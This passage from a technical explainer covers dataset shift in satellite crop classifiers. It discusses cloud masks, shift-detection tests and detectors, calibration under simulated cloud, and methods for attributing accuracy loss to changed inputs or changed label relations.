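6. Use the value that 95% of the training examples fall below as the threshold. New places with a higher index are outside the area of applicability.

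Step 5 ties the area to the claimed accuracy. In cross-validation, the model predicts each example after training only on the other folds, so the example's distance to those folds shows how far it was from the training data when the model's error was measured.

Meyer and Pebesma chose the threshold using 972 simulations in which they knew the true value everywhere in Europe. With the threshold at 95%, the error inside the area almost exactly matched the cross-validation error on average. In one simulation with 50 training locations and true values between 0 and 1, the typical error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.38 outside, while the cross-validation error was 0.08. A common measure of uncertainty, the disagreement among the model's decision trees, did not show where the large errors were.

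The choice of folds can considerably change the area where an error estimate holds. In another simulation, the training data came in 50 tight clusters. Random folds gave an error of 0.021, which held only in a small area close to the clusters. Holding out whole clusters gave a higher error of 0.039, which held roughly over a much larger area. A user can report either error for its own area, but should not claim the lower error for the larger area.

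Step 3 compares the new place with every training example, so a written record is not enough for this method. If half of the examples came from hot, dry places and half from cold, wet ones, separate summaries of temperature and rainfall would suggest that a hot, wet place was covered, although it is far from every example. The user needs the training data, or at least a table of the variables for each example, along with the folds and the importance weights. A developer who can't share any of this can calculate the area and publish it with the map, as Meyer and Pebesma recommend.

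They present the method as a first attempt. Their simulated variables predicted the outcome very well, so most of the errors came from gaps in the training data. In harder tasks, the index will be less closely related to error. A high index means only that the result is uncertain, since the model may happen to be right in an unfamiliar place. Under concept shift, the model can also be wrong even where the index is zero.

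The index also depends on a single nearest example, so one isolated training point counts as much as a dense group. Meyer and Pebesma's software now also counts how many training examples lie within the threshold distance, which helps separate rare conditions from covered ones, according to *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024). The rule for setting the threshold has also changed. *waywiser* (2023), which describes another software package for spatial models, gives the rule from the published 2021 version of the method as the 75th percentile of the training values plus 1.5 times the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Different versions of the rule can produce different boundaries, so a map should state which one it uses.

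For image classifiers, distances between raw pixels mean little, so a user would have to compare the features that the network computes from each image. This comparison may fail on some of the cloudy images where it is most needed. When a network classifies a field in cloud shadow as water, it has probably computed features that resemble those of real water, so the distance to the training data would be short.

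### Deciding what to do

The user can accept the model if every important condition is covered and the estimated accuracy is high enough for the task. The accuracy needed depends on how much harm errors would do. An accuracy of 64% might be enough for choosing which fields to visit first, but hardly for deciding crop insurance payouts.

If some conditions are absent, the user can restrict the model to the others. In São Paulo, this would work for sugarcane but not for soybean. As Eberhardt, Schultz and colleagues explain in their 2016 study, sugarcane stays in the field for a year or more and farmers harvest it in the dry season, so an agency can map it when the sky is clear. Soybean and maize grow for up to four months, mostly under cloud. If the agency needs only the total area of each crop, the researchers suggest classifying a random sample of points in the clear parts of the images.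 The total would be biased, though, if farmers in cloudier places grew different crops.

Screening out cloudy images restricts the model automatically, but it reduces coverage. In *Spatial and Temporal Availability of Cloud-free Optical Observations in the Tropics*, Flores-Anderson, Cardille and colleagues (2023) combined images from two Landsat satellites and Sentinel-2 to find the longest wait for a clear view in each year. In areas where deforestation is advancing, that wait averaged about 120 days in Oceania and about 100 days in Asia, during which someone could clear a good deal of forest.

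### Errors in cloud masks

Screening is only as reliable as the cloud mask. Flores-Anderson and colleagues cite accuracies between 85% and 93%, depending on the reference data, for s2cloudless, a common mask for Sentinel-2.

Even a good mask lets many cloudy images through if most of the images are cloudy. Suppose a mask rejects 90% of cloudy images and keeps 90% of clear ones. If 650 of 1,000 images are cloudy, it keeps 315 clear images and 65 cloudy ones. About 17% of the images that pass are then cloudy, and the invented classifier's accuracy on them is 0.83 instead of 0.90. In Assis, where 800 of 1,000 images are cloudy, the share rises to 31% and accuracy falls to 0.78. On the benchmark, where 1% of images are cloudy, only about one in 900 of the images that pass would be cloudy, so a test there would make the same mask look nearly perfect.

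Flores-Anderson and colleagues checked their masks by looking at every image from 2021 for 300 locations. The Sentinel-2 mask counted about 6% too many views as clear overall, and about 14% too many in places with few clear views. The Landsat mask instead discarded about 23% of the usable views. They counted a view through thin cloud as usable if it would still reveal deforestation, so a stricter definition would make the Landsat mask look better and the Sentinel-2 mask look worse.

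Some of these errors affect particular landscapes. At one mountain location with seasonal snow, the masks marked 32 views as clear in the year, while people counted 66. A user who relies on such masks will lose clear images of snowy mountains, and a model retrained on the screened images would have too few examples of that landscape.

The comparison of the record with the conditions of use applies to the cloud mask as well as the classifier, because the mask may also face dataset shift. Xie, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *Auto-CM* that people have labelled clouds in only a small part of the world, so masks that learn from those labels may not work elsewhere. Other masks use physical rules, some of which depend on temperature readings that Sentinel-2 doesn't provide. Many newer commercial satellites record only four bands, which gives a mask even less information.

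A single cloud percentage for a whole scene avoids the work of masking but can be badly wrong for a small area. In *Can time-series of Landsat data be used to map the onset of growth at 78°N?*, a study of a valley on Svalbard, only 17 of 117 images showed any clear ground in the valley. Cloud cover over the valley often differed substantially from the percentage for the whole scene.

Users of ready-made mosaics should also check how the provider fills gaps. The NICFI-Planet mosaics of tropical forests come with clouds masked. But if every image of a place is cloudy, the provider uses the best of the cloudy pixels, as *Two Novel Cloud-Masking Algorithms Tested in a Tropical Forest Setting* explains. The mosaics are therefore most likely to contain leftover cloud in the cloudiest places.

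### Testing on local images

A local test measures accuracy directly, so the user doesn't have to rely on the assumption about accuracy within each condition. The user draws a random sample of images from the intended region and months, labels them and counts the errors. The sample need not be large. By the calculation above, 236 random local images would estimate local accuracy about as well as the entire benchmark of 10,000, and 1,000 would reduce the margin of error to about three points.

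The sample must include the cloudy images, even though they are harder to label, because leaving them out would repeat the mistake the test is supposed to detect. To label them, the agency could visit fields around Assis, ask farmers what they planted, or look for a clear image of the same field from another week of the season. The sample should also cover many farms, because neighbouring patches are not independent.

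If the model is not accurate enough in the test, the user can retrain it on local images, which recovered most of the lost accuracy in the cloud experiments. The retraining images must differ from those used for the final test. Meyer and Pebesma suggest using the dissimilarity index to decide where to collect new samples. For Assis, the record already indicates that these should include cloudy images from November to January.

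### Conditions that nobody recorded

The comparison can reveal only mismatches that someone thought to look for. Suppose that farmers near Assis burn crop residue, and that smoke dims some of the images. If the record has no field for smoke and the agency doesn't list it as a condition, neither the marks nor the accuracy estimate will reflect it. A user can see from an empty field that something is unknown, but has no such sign when the field is missing.

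Dataset builders and users often have similar training, so they may overlook the same things. Before January 2022, for example, most builders probably saw little reason to record which processing baseline they had used. An outsider may notice more; a farmer could mention the smoke, and a satellite engineer could ask about the processing software.

A record that lists each condition separately can also hide a missing combination, such as cloudy images of soybean. Checking every combination soon becomes impractical, because ten conditions with four levels each give more than a million combinations. The user has to choose the ones that seem most likely to matter, and may choose wrongly.

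Statistical tests can detect some of these mismatches in the incoming images. A test on randomly sampled local images includes unrecorded conditions in their actual proportions, even if nobody can name them. But it includes only the conditions that occur during the test, so if the agency tests its classifier in a season without fires, it won't learn how the classifier handles smoke.

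## Detecting shift from the incoming data

Images that reach a deployed model contain information about the conditions of use, even if nobody labels them. Smoke over Assis changes pixel values, so software that compares new images with training images can detect a difference even though the record has no field for smoke.

Such a comparison can detect only changes in P(x), the frequency of each kind of image. Label shift usually changes P(x), as in the wetland example, where the dark-green signature became rarer. Concept shift may leave P(x) unchanged. For example, if the agency starts to count fields with two crops a year as a separate class, the images stay the same, so no test on the images alone can detect the change.

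### Tests on batches of images

A two-sample test compares a reference sample, usually drawn from the training data, with a batch of new images. It measures how different the two are and calculates the p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if both came from the same distribution. People often raise an alarm when the p-value is below 0.05.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test works on one quantity at a time, such as an image's average brightness. Write F(z) for the share of reference images with a value of at most z, and G(z) for the same share of the new images. The test finds the widest gap between the two:

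D = max over z of |F(z) − G(z)|

Suppose that 80% of the reference images have a brightness of at most 0.15, compared with 50% of the new images, and that this is the widest gap between the two samples. Then D is 0.30. With n images in each sample, the threshold for an alarm at the 5% level is about 1.36 × √(2/n). The test raises no alarm with 20 images per sample, where the threshold is 0.43, but it does with 100, where the threshold is 0.19.

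An image classifier computes many features from each image, and a user can test each one separately for shift. The Bonferroni correction limits the overall rate of false alarms by dividing the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 32 features, the combined test raises an alarm only if at least one p-value is below 0.05 / 32 ≈ 0.0016.

Separate tests can miss an unusual combination of ordinary values, such as images that are both bright and low in contrast. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the features together. For m reference images x and n new images x′, the formula is

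MMD² = [1 / m(m−1)] Σ κ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1 / n(n−1)] Σ κ(x′ᵢ, x′ⱼ) − [2 / mn] Σ κ(xᵢ, x′ⱼ)

The first two sums leave out the comparison of an image with itself. The kernel κ(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / σ) measures similarity, from 1 for identical images to nearly 0 for very different ones, and σ sets how quickly it falls as images differ. The formula adds the average similarity within each group and subtracts twice the average similarity between the groups. If the averages are 0.60 within the reference sample, 0.62 within the new batch and 0.45 between them, MMD² is 0.60 + 0.62 − 0.90 = 0.32. Without a shift it would be close to zero. To get a p-value, software shuffles the images between the two groups many times and counts how often the shuffled groups differ at least as much as the real ones.

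Another approach is to train a classifier to tell old images from new ones. It learns from half of each group and then sorts the other half. If there is no difference to learn, it will be right about half the time. Suppose it sorts 62 of 100 held-out images correctly. Guessing would do that well only about 1% of the time, so the groups probably differ. A person can then look at the images the classifier most confidently labels as new.

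Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) made an early comparison of these tests in *Failing Loudly*, and later studies still build on it. They altered handwritten digits and small photographs, for example by adding noise, rotating images or removing part of a class, and counted how often each test detected the change. The best method ran Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the class probabilities from an ordinary trained classifier. It detected 19% of the shifts with 10 images, 47% with 100 and 79% with 10,000. The classifier trained to separate old data from new detected only 21% with 100 images but 67% with 10,000. The best method detected more than half of the large shifts with 20 images, but needed 10,000 to detect more than half of the small ones.

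### Scores for single images

A batch test can show that this week's images are unusual, but not which of them to distrust. An out-of-distribution detector scores each image separately. Some detectors use the classifier's output, assuming that a low top probability suggests an unfamiliar image. Others measure how far an image's internal features are from those of the training classes. A common measure, the Mahalanobis distance, gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training features vary little.

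The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen out-of-distribution image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen in-distribution one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) tested both approaches with free software. They trained a ResNet-18 network on RESISC45, a dataset of aerial scenes, and then used it on another, UCMerced, keeping only the classes the two datasets share. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4%. A larger network, ViT-B/16, fell from 98.8% to 91.5%.

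The batch tests generally detected the change more often as the batch grew from 16 to 32 to 64 images. The Cramér–von Mises test did well even with 16. These detection rates cover only batches from the second dataset, so a test that raised an alarm for every batch would have a perfect rate. The six single-image detectors had AUROCs of only 0.71 to 0.77. A threshold low enough to catch 95% of the UCMerced images would also have flagged 83% to 88% of the familiar ones.

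Averaging explains much of the difference. Suppose a detector's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for familiar images and one for shifted ones. An AUROC of 0.75 then means the centres are about 0.95 standard deviations apart, so the curves overlap heavily. The average score of 16 independent images has a quarter of the standard deviation of a single score, so the same gap becomes nearly four standard deviations wide and the AUROC rises above 0.99. A detector can therefore work well for monitoring a stream of images even if it is nearly useless for rejecting single ones.

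Waiting for a batch to fill delays detection. This could matter for drones on search-and-rescue missions, which interested Almansour and Tonguz, but the delay is acceptable for a monthly crop map.

### TARDIS

A detector could learn directly from examples of familiar and unfamiliar images, but users rarely know which of their incoming images are which. Ekim, Tadesse and colleagues (2024), in *Distribution Shifts at Scale*, present a method called TARDIS that makes up for this with surrogate labels, which are guesses that stand in for the true ones:

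1. Run a trained model on a sample of its training images and on a sample of new images, and save the internal features of each.
2. Sort all the images into clusters with similar features.
3. Label the new images in a cluster as out-of-distribution if training images make up less than a set share of it, such as 10%. Label the rest as in-distribution.
4. Train a simple classifier on these labels, and use it to score later images.

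The model stays the same, so its accuracy doesn't suffer. Ekim and colleagues tested the method in 17 setups. In seven, the conditions changed, for example from western to eastern Europe or from a flood in Nepal to one in the American Midwest. In the other ten, they withheld one land-cover class from training and treated its images as out-of-distribution. They compared each result with that of a classifier trained on the true labels, which is the best performance the method could be expected to match. In 13 of the 17 setups, the difference in AUROC was not statistically significant.

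Matching the upper bound is less impressive when the bound is low. When highways were the withheld class, TARDIS had an AUROC of 0.56 and the classifier with true labels had 0.63, so neither was much better than guessing. In all 17 setups, the new images came entirely from the shifted distribution, while a real stream would contain both shifted and unshifted images.

It's unclear whether TARDIS beats simpler detectors. Ekim and colleagues report average AUROCs of 0.98 for changed conditions and 0.95 for new classes, higher than those of five other detectors. But their results for the individual setups average only 0.95 and 0.88. The detector based on the top probability scored 0.92 and 0.90 in the same comparison, but only 0.72 in Almansour and Tonguz's experiment. A detector's score on one kind of shift is evidently a poor predictor of its score on another.

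Ekim and colleagues also applied TARDIS to a model that outlines farm fields, trained on Fields of the World, a dataset covering 24 regions. They drew 1,200 random Sentinel-2 scenes from land around the world. The method flagged many images of polar regions and of deserts in Australia, the Sahara and Patagonia. This is plausible, since the training images mostly show moderately moist farmland, but without labels the team could not check whether the model performed worse there. They used only scenes with less than 10% cloud, so the trial did not test how the model or the detector would handle cloudier ones.

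### Whether the model's confidence gives a warning

A classifier's confidence is the probability it assigns to the class it chooses. Low confidence does not reliably accompany errors, so the user needs a separate detector.

Calibration is the agreement between this confidence and how often the model is right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the disagreement by sorting predictions into bins of similar confidence:

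ECE = Σ (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

Suppose a model makes 60 predictions with 95% confidence, of which 54 are right, and 40 with 70% confidence, of which 24 are right. Its accuracy is 90% in the first bin and 60% in the second, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

Lehmann and colleagues measured ECE in their tests of 16 image encoders under simulated cloud. The models were well calibrated on clear images and became badly overconfident as the cloud thickened:

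| Cloud grade | Accuracy, all 16 encoders | ECE, geospatial foundation models | ECE, models pretrained on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.39 |

Almost all of the error was overconfidence, so at grade 5 the geospatial models must have averaged roughly 70% confidence while being right about 15% of the time.

Calibration on clear images did not help in choosing a model. The rank correlation between the encoders' calibration on clear images and at grade 3 was 0.07, even lower than the 0.39 for accuracy.

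The lack of cloudy images in pretraining may explain only part of the geospatial models' greater overconfidence, because the same gap appeared under motion blur and sensor noise. Lehmann and colleagues found that the geospatial encoders' features changed less when an image deteriorated, which may keep confidence high while the answer becomes wrong. This link is only a correlation, and one encoder, Panopticon, had stable features without being especially overconfident.

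The team tried three standard corrections. Temperature scaling divides the classifier's raw class scores by a number T before converting them to probabilities. For two classes scored 4 and 1, setting T to 1.5 lowers the confidence from 95% to 88%. The team chose T for each model using 400 clear images, as a developer without cloudy ones would have to. The resulting T corrects the small errors on clear images but is far too weak for cloudy ones. At grade 3, the geospatial models' ECE was 0.400 before the correction and 0.403 after.

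An ensemble averages several classifiers, in the hope that they will disagree about unfamiliar images. Here, five classifiers shared one encoder and differed only through randomness in initialization and training. The ensembles helped some models and harmed others. If the encoder represents a field in shadow as water, all five classifiers receive the same misleading features and will probably agree.

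The third correction was a Gaussian process, a type of classifier that also estimates its own uncertainty. It roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images, from 0.036 to 0.108. A user with labelled cloudy images could instead choose a separate T for each grade of cloud, but could also use those images to retrain the model, which would improve its accuracy as well.

Overconfidence also undermines abstention, the practice of passing a model's least confident predictions to a person. On clear images, setting aside the least confident 10% raised the accuracy of the rest. This gain shrank towards zero as the cloud thickened. At grade 5, accuracy is 15%, and setting aside 10% of the predictions would raise it only to 17% even if all of those were wrong. A user would have to reject nearly every prediction, but the confidence scores give little reason to do so.

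These results come from simulated clouds and from encoders that the team did not fine-tune. Uncertainty was more useful in a test on real disasters. In *SHRUG-FM*, Gonzalez-Calabuig, Cohrs and colleagues (2025) trained ensembles to map burned land, floods and landslides, and counted a map as a failure if its accuracy was below a set level. A third of the burned-land maps failed, compared with 14% of the half on which the ensemble's members disagreed least. For landslides, the same selection reduced failures only from 53% to 41%. The SHRUG-FM team had filtered the flood images for cloud, so their results don't contradict those of Lehmann and colleagues.

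### Changes that do no harm

A batch test measures whether the images have changed, not whether the model has become less accurate. Rabanser and colleagues trained a network on photographs of objects turned by up to 175 degrees and tested it on the remaining angles. Their shift tests detected the change, but the network was as accurate as before. They also found a shift in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose training and test sets should have the same distribution. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right than those in the test set. The p-value was about 3 in 10 billion, but the difference did no apparent harm.

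Larger batches make this problem worse. With 100,000 images in each sample, the alarm threshold for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test falls to 0.006, so a shift of less than one percentage point in the brightness distribution can trigger the alarm. A low p-value means that a difference is probably real, but the difference may still be small or unimportant.

Some methods look for signs of harm instead. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) uses disagreement between slightly different versions of a model. The method records how much the versions disagree on familiar data before deployment, then raises an alarm only if disagreement is unusually high afterwards. In hospital records from 2018 onwards, a model trained on earlier data lost little accuracy, and this method raised fewer needless alarms than the standard tests. However, its results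 on small batches were erratic. On a heart-disease dataset with a known loss of accuracy, it detected the problem with 50 patients 69% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points between runs. It also relies on the versions disagreeing when the model is wrong. Five classifiers on a shared encoder may fail to do so under cloud.

A few labels are a safer guide. Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the images that the old-versus-new classifier most confidently classifies as new, then checking the model's accuracy on them. In their experiments, this meant labelling 0.1% to 1% of the images. Because these are the most unusual images, the model's overall accuracy may be higher. The test in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) directly checks whether the model's error has risen too far above its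 normal level.

### False alarms from repeated testing

A single test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If the agency in Assis tests its images every day, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%, and the agency can expect about 18 false alarms in a year.

When real changes are rare, most alarms may be false. Suppose a real change affects the images on 10 of every 1,000 days, and the test detects it on 8 of them. On the other 990 days, the test raises about 50 false alarms. Only 8 of the 58 alarms, or 14%, are real. Staff who check every alarm will soon be tempted to ignore them.

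The Bonferroni correction can spread the 5% over the year, so that each daily test raises an alarm only if its p-value is below 0.05 / 365 = 0.00014. But this makes each test less sensitive. With 100 images in each sample, the threshold for D rises from 0.19 to 0.31, so the brightness gap of 0.30 no longer raises an alarm.

These figures assume that the images are independent, but neighbouring patches are not. Testing 100 patches from one satellite tile as if they were independent will raise false alarms far more than 5% of the time. Sampling from many tiles and dates reduces the problem.

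For continuous monitoring, statisticians often control the average time until a false alarm instead. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, treat the task as a betting game. A program bets that new items will score higher than reference items on some property, such as blurriness. Its return r on each item is the item's score minus the average score in the reference sample, and λ is the size of the bet. The running total M starts at zero and changes with each item:

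new M = (1 + old M) × (1 + λr)

If nothing has changed, the returns average zero and M grows by about 1 per item. With an alarm threshold of 1,000, a false alarm therefore takes at least 1,000 items on average. If a shift makes λr equal to 0.1 for every item, M grows by more than 10% per item and passes 1,000 after 48 items, even starting from zero.

The program may change the property it bets on as it learns from past items, which an ordinary test doesn't allow. The guarantee on false alarms is exact only in the limit of a large reference sample, but in the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, 30 reference items were enough to keep false alarms under control. A language model can also generate the properties in plain words. When the real change was simple, this method detected it fastest, and the alarm came with a description of it.

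### What a reference sample and metadata add

All these methods need a reference from before the change. A two-sample test needs the training images or their features, TARDIS needs a sample of those images, and even the method of Nguyen and colleagues, which doesn't use training data after deployment, needs stored results from familiar data. The reference determines which changes a test can detect. If the agency in Assis doesn't have the training data, it might use its own first 200 images. Most of these are cloudy, so later cloudy images match them and the test finds no shift. The test can detect a change during deployment, such as smoke, but not a mismatch with the training data that was there from the first day.

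A developer who can't share the training images could still share a summary. Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues reduced the features of a large pretraining collection to 64 cluster centres and measured each new image's distance from the nearest centre. They recommend that developers publish such centres with their models, along with the distributions of properties such as elevation. Users often can't get this information.

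Dating the images in a reference sample helps prevent needless alarms. A batch of January images will differ every year from a reference sample that covers the whole year. *Context-Aware Drift Detection* (2022) presents a method that lets a user name conditions that may vary, such as time of day, and tests only for changes that these conditions don't explain. A simpler solution is to compare the batch only with the reference images taken in January, if the images are dated.

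Statistical tests can detect a shift, but *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) points out that they often give little information about the cause, so a software fault can look like an ordinary seasonal change. Retraining the model would waste effort if the problem were an uncorrected offset in the Sentinel-2 files.

Testing the metadata directly can narrow the search. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes a chest X-ray system by Merkow and colleagues that tests the metadata as well as the images and the model's outputs. The system uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for numbers such as age and a chi-squared test to compare counts in categories such as sex. The agency could do the same with cloud percentage, sensor and processing baseline.

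Metadata can also show which images cause the alarms. Nazar, a monitoring system for models on mobile phones that Hao, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe in *Nazar*, flags an image when the model's confidence is below 90%. It stores each flag with the time, place, weather and device, and searches for conditions under which flags are unusually common, such as snow. Suppose that the agency did this with 1,000 satellite images:

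| Processing baseline | Images | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 04.00 | 800 | 40 | 5% |
| 04.00 or later | 200 | 120 | 60% |

The detector makes mistakes on individual images, but the difference between the groups is far too large to be chance. This suggests that the offset is the cause, which the agency can test by subtracting 1,000 from the values in the newer files and checking whether the flags disappear.

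Grouping flags by metadata helps only if the detector reacts to the problem. A model that is confidently wrong under cloud would produce few flags for cloudy images, so a detector based on confidence could miss the cause. Adding distances between features or tests on the cloud percentage would help. Grouping by metadata also can't separate conditions that change together. If all the newer files came from the rainy season, the table would look the same whether the offset or the cloud caused the problem.

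## Finding which change caused a loss of accuracy

Suppose the agency in Assis labels some of its own images and finds that the classifier makes three times as many errors on them as on the developer's test images. Some kinds of image may have become more common, or the same images may now need different labels. The agency needs to know which change occurred before it pays for a remedy.

If hazy images have become more common but their correct labels haven't changed, the agency can retrain the model with more weight on the hazy training images. If the correct labels have changed, the agency needs new labels, because extra weight would reinforce the outdated ones. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) describes a similar problem in hospitals. A new scanner and a change in disease prevalence can alter a model's outputs in similar ways,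 but methods that correct for the scanner fail when prevalence has changed.

### A decomposition by hand

Take an invented classifier with these results:

| Kind of image | Share in training | Share in deployment | Error in training conditions | Error in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 40% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Hazy | 10% | 60% | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The overall error rose from 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.065 in training conditions to 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.200 in deployment, an increase of 0.135. Both the mix of images and the error on hazy images have changed. For now, we assume that the hazy images look the same as before, so the higher error on them comes from a changed relation between input and label.

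We can separate the two causes by changing one at a time. With the new mix and the old error rates, the overall error would be 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.140, so the mix accounts for 0.075 of the increase and the relation for the remaining 0.060. If the relation changes first instead, the old mix and the new error rates would give an overall error of 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.075, so the relation accounts for only 0.010 and the mix for 0.125.

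The answers differ because the two changes reinforce each other. The extra errors on hazy images reduce accuracy more when 60% of images are hazy than when 10% are. This joint effect is 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.050, and the change counted second gets all of it. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, averages each change's contribution over all possible orders. It assigns 0.100 to the mix and 0.035 to the relation.

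An average divides responsibility fairly, but someone choosing a repair needs to know how much each repair would help. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) defines the repair gain as the improvement from undoing one change while all the others stay in place. Restoring the old error rate on hazy images would lower the overall error by 0.060, and restoring the old mix would lower it by 0.125. These gains add up to 0.185, more than the whole increase, because both include the joint effect, which either repair alone would remove.

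The agency also needs enough labels to trust the result. If it labels 100 random images, about 60 will be hazy, and the model will be wrong on about 18 of those 60. The true error rate on hazy images could be between about 18% and 42%, so it may still be 20%. With 1,000 labelled images, the range narrows to 26–34%, and the agency can be fairly sure that the error rate has risen.

Even then, the assumption that hazy images look the same as before may be wrong. If the haze has become thicker, the inputs have changed, but a table with only two kinds of image will wrongly show the effect as a change in the relation between inputs and labels.

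### Comparing only the inputs that both datasets share

Finer categories reduce this problem but create another. If thick cloud never occurs in training, nobody can measure the model's old error on it, so there is nothing to compare the new error with. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, therefore compare the relation only on inputs that are reasonably common in both datasets. With p(x) for the frequency of an input in training and q(x) for its frequency in deployment, they define a shared distribution

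s(x) ∝ p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

The symbol ∝ means that the values still have to be scaled to add up to 1. Write R_P(x) for the model's average error on input x under the training relation, R_Q(x) for the same under the deployment relation, and E for an average over the distribution in its subscript. The increase in error splits into three terms:

E_q[R_Q] − E_p[R_P] = (E_s[R_P] − E_p[R_P]) + E_s[R_Q − R_P] + (E_q[R_Q] − E_s[R_Q])

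The middle term measures the changed relation, and the outer two measure the changed inputs. In the haze example, s is 0.9 × 0.4 / 1.3 = 0.277 for clear images and 0.1 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 0.086 for hazy ones, which scales to 76% and 24%. The three terms are 0.020, 0.024 and 0.091. There are now four answers for the same data:

| Method | Due to the mix | Due to the relation |
|---|---|---|
| Change the mix first | 0.075 | 0.060 |
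| Change the relation first | 0.125 | 0.010 |
| Shapley average | 0.100 | 0.035 |
| Shared distribution | 0.111 | 0.024 |

All four methods attribute more of the increase to the mix than to the relation, but the relation's share ranges from 7% to 44%. A statement such as "a third of the loss is due to concept shift" therefore means little without the method used to calculate it.

For whole images, Cai and colleagues estimate the weights with an old-versus-new classifier like the one used to detect shift. If there are equally many training and deployment inputs, each training input is weighted by the estimated probability that it came from deployment, and each deployment input by the estimated probability that it came from training. Inputs that the classifier can place with certainty therefore get weights near zero. The weighted average errors on the two sets give the two middle quantities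 in the formula.

Each term suggests a remedy. A large first term means difficult inputs that occur in training are more common in deployment, so reweighting may be enough. A large middle term calls for new labels or for extra features that explain the difference. If the last term is the largest, the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in training, and the remedy is to collect more of them. Cai and colleagues caution that the division between the first and last terms can be somewhat arbitrary.

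They tested this on census data, with models that predict whether a person has a job. In one test, the training data had too many people aged 25 or under, and reweighting it raised accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%. In a more extreme version, the training data had nobody over 25. The first term was smaller than in the first test, and the last term dominated. Since there was nobody older to reweight, they trained a new model on people of all ages, which raised accuracy from 66% to 73%.

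In another test, Cai and colleagues left education out of the features. A model trained on data from West Virginia was right for 70% of people there but only 61% in Maryland, where people tend to have more education. The decomposition attributed much of the loss to a change in the relation between the features and the outcome, and adding education raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. Because the researchers created these shifts themselves, the tests show that the method can recover a known cause, but not how easily an analyst would think of education without knowing the answer.

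The method also helped to explain why domain-adversarial training failed to improve land-use classification in satellite images. This training pushes a network to compute features that look alike for old and new images. The network was trained on images from before 2013 and did no better than an ordinary network on images from 2016 onwards. Domain-adversarial training reduced the loss of accuracy due to changed features, as intended, but increased the loss due to the relation between features and labels. This can happen because images with the same features may still need different labels.

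### Attribution with a causal graph

A real deployment may involve many changes at once. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, extend the Shapley calculation to any number of them. They start from a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which. For a crop map, the season might influence both the crops and the clouds, and all three might influence the image. Each variable has a mechanism, which is its distribution given its direct causes. The calculation has four steps:

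1. Choose a set of mechanisms and switch them to their deployment versions, leaving the others as they were in training.
2. Estimate the model's error under this combination by reweighting training examples.
3. Repeat this for every possible set.
4. For each mechanism, average the change in error that it causes when it joins the set, over all orders in which the mechanisms could join.

With three mechanisms there are eight sets, and with ten there are 1,024, so larger graphs require approximations.

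Zhang and colleagues use a model that predicts a number y as φ times an input x to show why the causal graph is necessary. In one scenario, y causes x and the average of y shifts from μ₁ to μ₂. In the other, x causes y and the average of x shifts by the same amount. The squared error rises by (1 − φ)² (μ₂² − μ₁²) in both. With φ = 0.5 and a shift from 1 to 3, the increase is 0.25 × 8 = 2, but it is due to a change in the distribution of y in the first scenario and of x in the second. Data alone generally cannot establish which variable causes which, so someone has to supply that knowledge.

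The method also requires a record of every variable in the graph and training data that includes every deployment condition. *ShapShift* (2026) notes that earlier work either relies on expert knowledge or on assumptions about causes or the form of the shift, or gives only a coarse breakdown.

### How often the relation changes

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, used the shared-distribution method to find out which kind of shift does more damage in practice. Their benchmark, WhyShift, consists of tables of census and traffic data, with models trained in one place or period and used in another. They examined 169 pairs in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. In 87% of these, the changed relation accounted for more than half of the loss. (The paper's introduction gives 80%.)

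One explanation for a change in the relation between features and outcome is that tables leave out much of what determines the outcome. A model trained in California to predict whether people earn more than $50,000 lost 10.3 points of accuracy in Puerto Rico, and a change in this relation accounted for 89% of the loss. Adding a feature for how well each person speaks English reduced the loss to 2.1 points. Losses over time can have a different main cause. A model that predicts who has public health insurance lost 6.4 points between 2010 and 2017, and a change in the relation accounted for only 13% of that loss.

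Liu and colleagues expect changed relations to be less common in image data, because an image usually contains most of what a person needs to label it. This reason is weaker for land cover, where labels often come from a map or a field visit and a single image may not show whether a green field is pasture or young wheat. If the local mix of pasture and wheat changes, the best label for the same pixels changes too. Land-cover data may therefore resemble census tables more than photographs in this respect, but WhyShift contains no images, so it cannot confirm this.

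### Finding the subgroup where the loss occurs

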